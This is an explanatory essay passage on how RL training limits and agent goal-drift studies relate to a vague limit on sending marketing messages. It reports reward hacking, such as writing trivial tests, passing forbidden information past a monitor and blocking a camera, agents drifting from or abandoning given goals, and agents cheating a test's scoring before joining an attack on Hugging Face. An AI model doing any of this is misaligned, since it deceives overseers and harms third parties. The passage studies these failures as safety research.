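Reinforcement learning changes an AI model through a long series of small updates, each meant to raise a score. The model's policy is the probability it gives each possible response. In each round, a training program samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

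For open-ended tasks, the score often comes from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict people's preferences from their choices between pairs of responses. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), suits vague aims because people can say which of two answers is more helpful without defining "helpful". But the reward model only approximates their judgement, and training can reinforce responses that it mistakenly scores too highly.

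Researchers limit this process in two ways. They bound how far each update can move the model from the version just before it (a step check), or they penalize distance from a fixed earlier version (roughly a start check). They adopted these limits to keep training stable and the proxy accurate. None of the research below is about vague words or the heap paradox, so relating it to tolerance is an interpretation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to discussing vagueness when it mentions in passing that AI systems will increasingly work in complex environments with "vague success criteria".

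### Measuring how far a model has moved

The usual measure of the difference between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For policies P and Q that choose among responses a, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)).

For each response, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under P than under Q, then average over the responses P gives. The result is zero if the policies agree. It is about 0.02 if P is a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and Q is a fair coin.

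Small steps in one direction add up quickly on this measure. If two bell curves each have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are a distance m apart, the divergence between them is m²/2. A shift of 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of 0.005, and someone shown a single number drawn from one of the two curves would guess the right curve only 52 per cent of the time. A hundred such shifts in the same direction move the curve by 10, so that it hardly overlaps the original, and the divergence from the start is then 50, which is 10,000 times the divergence for one shift.

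The divergences of the hundred steps add up to only 0.5, so a supervisor who relied on that sum would underestimate the optimizer's real divergence by a factor of 100. The sum would be right on average if the steps went up or down at random, because the total shift would then typically be about 1 and the average divergence would be 0.5. The square root of the divergence does add up along a straight path, and researchers often use it as a measure of distance.

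### Limits on each update

A training program has data only from the policy it has just run. It can use this data to estimate how well a new policy would do, but the estimate becomes less reliable the more the two policies differ. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proves that the new policy's true performance is at least the estimate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. If each update maximizes this lower bound, performance never falls from one update to the next. The theoretical penalty would make the steps very small, so the practical version instead caps the average divergence across states, which makes the guarantee approximate.

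*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (PPO; Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaced the cap with a simpler method called clipping. At the paper's best setting, the program gains nothing by making a good response more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the old policy, or a bad one less than 0.8 times as likely. The new policy then becomes the old one, and the same limits apply to the next update. If every update made a response 1.2 times as likely, its probability would rise from 1 per cent to 55 per cent after 22 updates.

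Such limits make training work much better. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, training with clipping averaged 0.82 and training with no limit averaged −0.39. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also bounds the divergence of each new policy from the previous one.

TRPO's guarantee, however, covers only the score the developer chose. If the mailing system's score counts only sign-ups, the system can drift from the developer's intention without the score ever falling, just as the self-torturer's pain grows while his bank balance never falls.

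### A penalty for leaving the starting point

In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for distance from a reference model, often the model before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. Many training programs combine this penalty with a limit on the size of each step. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reference stays frozen while the "old" policy keeps changing.

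Suppose the reward rises by 1 for each unit that the bell curve moves, and β is 0.5. The reward minus the penalty for a shift of m is then m − 0.25m², which is highest at m = 2. With β at 0.1, the best shift is 10. This penalty stops the policy partway because it grows with the total distance, but it doesn't set a maximum distance. If the reward were ten times as large, the policy would move ten times as far.

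### A rising score and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses, then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against these proxies. Since they could run the gold model at any time, they could compare the proxy's score with the true one at every distance from the starting point.

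They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed these formulas:

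- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much the true score gains at first, and β (here not the strength of the penalty) reflects how quickly the gain wears off. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

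PPO limited the size of each update throughout the reinforcement learning runs, but this did not prevent the decline. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, as it does for a bell curve that keeps moving in one direction. The limit slowed this growth. It also seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

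In this experiment, a penalty for distance from the initial policy limited the damage but did not lead to better responses at a given distance. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because the policy starts to produce responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep raising its scores as answers get longer. Similarly, a company that surveyed only subscribers who received 2 to 8 messages a month might conclude that more messages are always fine.

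In the experiment, the gold model always scored one response higher than the other, however small the difference, so the aim was not vague. Over-optimization therefore does not depend on vagueness. But when the aim is vague, developers have no gold score to show them when performance peaks.

### What later work found

The same pattern appears in methods that train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the true score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

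Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the achievable true gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds about log M, allowing more divergence adds no benefit and risks over-optimization. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This is a 500-fold increase in data, but log M only about doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, so the simple formula predicts a gain about 40 per cent larger.

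The predicted curve fitted well, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The tests used best-of-n and a way of reweighting sampled responses. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work. Still, the rule is a principled way to set the allowance of a start check. It lets the system move further from its starting point only as the evidence behind its score grows, and even a small increase in distance requires much more evidence.

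Some developers have dropped the reference model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty slows training and that recent papers omit it for tasks where a rule can check the answer. Dropping the penalty is riskier with a learned reward model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) measured divergence both from the reference and between consecutive policies. With a well-tuned penalty, the policy moved away from the reference at first and then only slowly. Training that instead rewarded varied responses did not reliably control how far the policy moved.

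Ackermann and colleagues propose another replacement, which penalizes steep slopes in the reward. They argue that a proxy is often wrong at sharp peaks, where a small change in a response changes its score a lot. In their experiments, this penalty worked better than a KL penalty and prevented models from fooling an AI judge on maths problems. They acknowledge that training might still settle in a region that is flat but wrong. That limitation matters for gradual drift, which has no sharp peaks. If each extra message earns exactly 1, the slope is the same at 20 messages as at 90, so a penalty on slopes does not favour stopping at either.

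### Moving the reference model forward

A fixed reference also holds back useful learning. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a team at the chip company NVIDIA found that as the policy moved away from it, the penalty came to dominate training, so updates had less and less effect. They therefore replaced the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimizer's internal state. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in eight successive runs on maths, coding, science and logic problems, and later added tasks that involved following instructions. They generally replaced the reference when test scores fell or stopped improving.

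When the team simply extended the first run, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, its test scores kept improving. It finished 13.9 percentage points above the starting model in coding and 54.8 above it on logic puzzles. The resets can't be credited with all of these gains, because the training recipe included other changes and some of the improvement on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. Ackermann and colleagues also found that, in RLHF on a summarization task, resets improved results and led training to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

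*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference for a different purpose. Its method rewards a model for shorter reasoning, but a model that changes too fast may learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Refreshing the reference at regular intervals acts as a step check, because it lets the reference follow the model's progress while preventing any "single large drift".

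Resetting the reference, like resetting the mailing system's baseline every year, turns the start check into a step check with longer steps. In the bell-curve example with β at 0.5, the policy moves 2 units and stops. If the developers then make that policy the new reference, it moves another 2. After four resets it has moved 10 units and its divergence from the original is 50, but the divergence used in the penalty has never exceeded 2. NVIDIA's team also reset the reference when the policy's divergence from it suddenly jumped. With a vague aim, such a jump might be the warning that a start check is supposed to give, and a reset would remove it.

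NVIDIA's resets were reasonable because programs checked most of the answers, and a correct solution to a maths problem remains correct however far the model has moved. A company that tells its system not to pester people has no such fixed check. It could still reset the reference to help training, but it should keep measuring the distance from the original model and have people directly compare how the original and current models behave.

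Renewing the judgement works better in theory than merely moving the reference. Gao and colleagues consider what happens if developers collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model k times along the way. If the distances add up and α and β stay the same, each stage of length d/k contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The true score is higher by βd log k than with a single reward model. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the calculation assumes that the judges' standard stays fixed. If people compare only responses from the current model with one another, their standard may shift as the model changes.

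### What to compare the world with

Designers face the same choice of baseline when they want a machine to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtracted a penalty from the reward at every step, in proportion to the difference between the present state of the world and a baseline state. They tested three baselines in small grid worlds.

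The first baseline is the starting state. This works when the machine is the only thing that changes the world, but otherwise it gives the machine a reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would put the starting state out of reach, so under two of the three measures of difference tested, the machine took the dish off the belt. A mailing system with this baseline might hide the unsubscribe link, because subscribers who leave on their own also move the list away from its starting state.

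The second baseline, inaction, is the state the world would be in if the machine had never done anything. The machine now leaves the sushi alone, but it may undo its own good work. In another test, it earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the machine had done nothing, so under several versions of the penalty the machine collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

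The third baseline is stepwise inaction, the state the world would be in if the machine had done nothing at its latest step only. This baseline penalizes the machine once for each change, when the change is made, so the machine gains nothing by undoing it. To catch delayed harm, the method also projects the actual state and the baseline state forward, assuming the machine does nothing more. This baseline avoided both faults. It gave the best results overall when the penalty measured how much harder it had become to reach other states or achieve other goals.

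Stepwise inaction is also the baseline that includes all earlier changes, and none of these tests involved a long series of small changes. Suppose each extra monthly message earns the company 1 every month, and the penalty is 5 for each message of difference from the baseline. With the starting state as baseline, the system loses 5 every month for each extra message, so it never adds one. With stepwise inaction, where doing nothing means keeping last month's number, it loses 5 only once for each extra message. The gains match that penalty after five months, so a system that looks further ahead will keep adding messages.

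Krakovna and colleagues point out a related weakness. On a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so a machine that spills the coffee while driving gets no penalty. A better default would be to follow the road, but they found it hard to define such a default for every task. For the mailing system, someone has to decide whether "doing nothing" means sending last month's number, the original 2 or none.

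### Approval from a far-sighted overseer

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) limits how far ahead training optimizes rather than how far it moves the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what it makes possible later, so a model can learn a plan whose early steps look innocent and whose later steps exploit them. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's prediction of how useful it will be. The overseer predicts this without seeing how the action turns out.

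In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second stage easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on thorough, unseen tests. With MONA, the same feedback produced a lower measured reward and better code. In a simulated loan task, ordinary training, but not MONA, taught a model to pass on forbidden information in a form that a monitor missed. In a grid world, a machine could block a camera to collect the same reward twice, and it did so more often the more steps ahead it was trained to optimize.

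The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the cheating in the loan task returned. MONA also has a drawback, since a model cannot learn excellent strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. For this reason, they recommended it for much more capable systems whose plans people could no longer follow, and not for the systems of early 2025.

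MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear, and drift by small steps is mostly of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as one in which the high reward requires at least two steps together. The mailing system's increases don't fit this definition, because each one brings in sign-ups by itself. An overseer who finds every increase harmless will approve all 98, and the system can reach 100 without a long-term plan.

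Foresight could help if the overseer considers where a series of increases is leading. But Farquhar and colleagues also advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and this advice can backfire when the aim is vague. An increase from 19 messages to 20 is easy to understand but too small to reveal where to draw a line. MONA allows the overseer to compare each proposed number with the original 2 rather than the previous number, because this does not require waiting to see how the increase turns out.

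## Language-model agents on long tasks

A model can also depart from its instructions after training. A language-model agent is a model that works through a task by taking many actions in turn, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Its internal settings stay fixed, but the text it reads before each action keeps growing and usually includes a record of what it has already done. When such an agent moves away from the goal in its instructions, researchers call this "goal drift".

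The term "drift" covers several different failures. An agent may take many small steps that each look acceptable but add up to something unacceptable, as the mailing system does. It may also make an occasional large mistake that nobody notices, or knowingly take an action that is out of bounds. Only the first of these failures fits the heap paradox.

### Twenty edits that should cancel out

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how a document changes when a model edits it many times. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including ledgers, recipes and subtitles, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. For example, one instruction splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and its partner merges them back into date order. A model that made both edits perfectly would end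 up with the original ledger. Each pair is one round trip, so ten round trips make 20 edits.

After each round trip, the researchers ran a start check, comparing the document with the original. A program written for each field broke the document into its parts and scored the match. Changing a recipe's 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms did not affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowered it sharply. The models could not make this comparison themselves, because they made each edit in a separate session and saw only the current version.

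All 19 models lost content, about half of it on average. The best three lost about 25 per cent. The table gives scores out of 100 for these three and two others. A large loss is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large loss | Share of damage from large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
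| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% | 87% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% | 93% |

Early scores predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but finished nearly 16 points apart. Both would have finished at about 40 if every later round trip had removed the same proportion as the first. The damage continued beyond 20 edits. In a longer test, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60 after 100 edits, although it lost content more slowly in the second half.

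The type of document mattered too. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields.

### Sudden losses behind a smooth average

The average scores fall smoothly, which could result from many small errors or from sudden large losses in different documents at different times. Suppose 100 documents each lose 25 points in a single round trip, with ten documents losing them in each of the ten round trips. The average falls by 2.5 points per round trip, just as it would if every document lost 2.5 points each time.

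Laban and colleagues examined individual runs. In some rounds the document came back almost perfect, and in a few it lost 10 to 30 points or more. These large losses account for about 80 per cent of the total damage, so the researchers reject "death by a thousand cuts" as a description. Stronger models did better because their large errors came later and less often, but they were no better at avoiding small errors.

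This counts against reading the loss as a heap paradox, since few people would accept a step in which a ledger lost a quarter of its entries. However, the 10-point threshold is a chosen cutoff, and because a round trip contains two edits, some of the large losses may be the sum of two smaller ones. Small errors, each of which a user might have tolerated, account for only about 5 of the 28.5 points that GPT 5.4 lost.

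The models in this experiment also had no reward for damaging a document, but damage can build up without one. A later edit cannot restore an entry that the model no longer sees, so errors in a document do not cancel out, unlike random changes in the number of messages.

A step check would work better here than for the mailing system, since anyone who carefully compared the versions before and after a large loss could see it. But people often delegate work because they lack the time or knowledge to check it. Asking another model to check may not help much. Laban and colleagues tried general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, and these explained at most a quarter of the variation in the detailed scores.

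Letting the models run code and edit files with tools also didn't help. The four models tested this way finished 6 points lower on average, although the tools were basic. Document length made a larger difference. GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and at 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

Progress has been fast. GPT 4o, a model from 2024, finished the main test with a score of 14.7, and GPT 5.4 reached 71.5 only 16 months later. *WordEval* (2026) tested newer models on separate edits to Word documents, so its results show which kinds of mistake remain but not how they accumulate. Claude Opus 5 failed 83 cases, and in 59 of them it produced a valid document that contained a mistake. Nearly three quarters of those 59 had a wrong setting, such as the format of the footnote numbers, or a wrong structure. Only about five involved a change in the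 wrong place or one nobody had requested. Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no document in 41.7 per cent of cases, which a user would notice immediately.

*DocOps* (2026) comes closer to the language of the paradox. It reports that agents often make "locally plausible edits" but lose track of the document as a whole, for instance by changing the order of its sheets or damaging its formulas. However, a step in the paradox, such as an increase from 19 messages to 20, looks acceptable because it is small, while an edit that corrects one cell and breaks a formula elsewhere looks acceptable because the reviewer is looking only at that cell. Someone who checked the whole spreadsheet would find a definite error at a definite step.

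### Keeping to a goal under pressure

Other experiments test whether an agent keeps pursuing the goal it was given. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions might tell it to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then receives emails and news reports that push it towards profit, but no order to change its goal. The researchers compared the share of money the agent put into companies that fit its goal with the share in an undisturbed run. If that share is 80 per cent when the agent is left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2.

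All four models tested drifted to some extent. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Most agents drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought suitable shares after 64. Agents were generally worse at selling the unsuitable shares they already held than at choosing suitable new ones.

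To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The agents then drifted much less, so length alone could not explain the effect. When the record instead contained many meaningless replies attributed to the agent, agents tended to continue the pattern. The researchers call this only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, an agent's past actions serve as precedents for its next one, as van Meegeren's earlier forgeries did for the experts who judged his later ones.

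These scores cannot show whether an agent drifted gradually, because each one covers everything the agent has done so far. Suppose an agent invests the same amount every quarter, follows its goal perfectly for 15 quarters and then abandons it completely. Its score will then climb gradually, reaching 0.25 after 20 quarters and 0.5 after 30, even though its behavior changed only once.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same simulation but scored each quarter separately:

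drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investment − unsuitable investment) / total budget

An agent with 80 per cent of its budget in suitable companies and 20 per cent in unsuitable ones again scores 0.2, but its score can now return to zero if it corrects itself. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Only GPT-4o-mini, the older model in the comparison, clearly drifted.

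### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon and colleagues then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason at length before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal. In a version where GPT-4o-mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old shares.

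An agent that takes over in this way is like a new reviewer who joins the mailing company when it already sends 50 messages a month and treats 50 as normal. The comparison is imperfect, because the new agent receives the whole departure at once. Its instructions also still state the original goal, so it can run a start check.

Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did not fully return to its goal until the instructions said that the budget included shares the fund already held. In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the standing instructions after 15 quarters, without drawing attention to the change. The agents almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, which was a failure to switch rather than a gradual drift.

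The effect of an inherited record also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues repeated the experiments in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pressed them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered better in this setting after inheriting a record. "Drift" here means only departure from instructions, and many people would think an agent had behaved better if it drifted towards treating the sickest first.

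In both trading studies, every company belonged to one of two groups and the right choice was always fairly clear, so neither study tested a vague aim. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* uses more realistic programming tasks, but the limits it studies are explicit. These experiments test whether an agent retains its goal. The mailing system, however, could retain the goal "do not pester anyone" throughout and still reach 100 messages, because its difficulty is deciding what counts as pestering.

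### One more search

The best match for the mailing system comes from *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching. Shen, Gong and colleagues write that goal drift "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions". In one of their examples, an agent needs to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. The first search gives her name, but the agent runs three more searches on the same film before moving on. Any of these might have found something useful. Similarly, in a team of agents, the agent that checks answers may keep rejecting good ones because another check always seems prudent. This resembles the author who always has time for one more newspaper article.

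Shen and colleagues trained a second model to supervise the working agent. At each step, the supervisor quickly estimates how much an intervention could change the result. If the estimate is high enough, it reasons at more length and writes a correction. During training, the researchers restarted the agent from the same point with and without a correction, and compared the results.

On seven sets of questions, the trained supervisor raised the average score by 6.66 points, from 42.70 to 49.36, with only 0.93 interventions per question. Without this training, the same supervisor added 1.84 points. Training it to plan the work beforehand or check the answer afterwards also helped less than training it to intervene along the way. When the trained supervisor intervened as often as possible, the gain rose to 17.11 points. In a team of five agents, it added 5.34 points by reviewing every handover.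 An untrained supervisor doing the same job lowered the score by 7.14 points and more than doubled the number of turns the team took.

These gains show that supervision during the task can help, but not that the errors were gradual. The gain per intervention was largest when the supervisor intervened rarely, which suggests that some moments mattered much more than others. More interventions still raised the total gain, so the errors were probably not confined to one moment. However, the supervisor was a stronger model than the agent it was trained with, and part of the gain may come from the stronger model doing more of the work. The supervised agents were also small, older models, and a current model might not waste the three searches.

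*Goal-Drift Probes* used classifiers to predict failure three steps in advance from the internal activity of a small agent performing simulated household tasks. The classifiers scored 0.989 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The failure may build up before it becomes visible, but it is equally possible that the agent had already made one fatal mistake and the classifiers detected its effects.

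### Agents that recognized the limit

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that agents often stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some also questioned whether it was ethical, but such doubts very rarely changed what they did. This fits agents knowingly departing from their task much better than drifting from it unnoticed. Some of it was gradual. The attack grew out of earlier joint efforts to cheat the test's scoring, and some agents justified joining by pointing out that others already had. The share of agents on their shared message board who were taking part also rose from about 20 per cent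 to over 90 per cent. But that rise took less than a day, and moving from cheating on a test to attacking another company is a large step that a reviewer could have recognized. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose during training, so it could have built up more slowly there.

### A test to tell the patterns apart

A final score cannot distinguish these patterns. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers are increasingly measuring individual steps instead. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that an overall drift score combines. In one, the goal has disappeared from the text the agent reads; in the other, the goal is still there, but the agent no longer connects it to the thing it is about. The mailing system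 illustrates a further possibility, in which an agent has the right goal and applies it to the right subscribers but approves too many small increases.

A good test would combine a vague limit with a reward for approaching it, which none of these experiments did. Researchers could give an agent the mailing task with simulated subscribers, reward it for sign-ups and let it change the number, length and tone of messages. They would save the state after every change and calculate what share of the total departure came from the largest single step. That share is about 1 per cent for 98 equal increases and 100 per cent for a document whose only change is one large loss. They would have to calculate it separately for each run, because averaging the runs first would hide any jumps.

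A small change can be a clear violation, so the steps should be judged by people as well as measured by size. Arike and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gradually spreads into folders it has no permission to change. Changing even one line there breaks the rule. One group of judges would compare pairs of neighbouring states, shown in random order so that seeing the drift build up could not shift their standard. Another group would compare only the first state with the last. The agent's written reasoning would provide further evidence.

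| Pattern | Neighbouring states | First and last states | Agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tolerable steps | People accept nearly every step | People reject the change | Treats each step as permitted |
| Rare large errors | People reject one or two steps | People reject the change | Shows no awareness of the damage |
| Knowing departure | People reject the steps that cross the limit | People reject the change | Recognizes that the action is out of bounds |

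The reasoning is the weakest of these sources, since an agent may leave out a problem it has recognized. Researchers could also show the action to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the instructions permit it. If the answer is no, the original agent could probably have recognized the problem too, though it may not have checked at the time.

Restarting the agent from just before its largest step would help distinguish rare errors from small rewarded steps. Shen and colleagues already restart agents from saved points in training, so the method is practical. GPT 5.4 suffered a large loss in the first round trip in about 14 per cent of Laban's runs. If such losses occurred at random, about six out of seven repeats of a damaged first round trip would avoid one, although a particularly difficult document might fail every time. By contrast, a mailing agent that gains from every increase would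 climb to 100 messages again in nearly every repeat, wherever the researchers restarted it.
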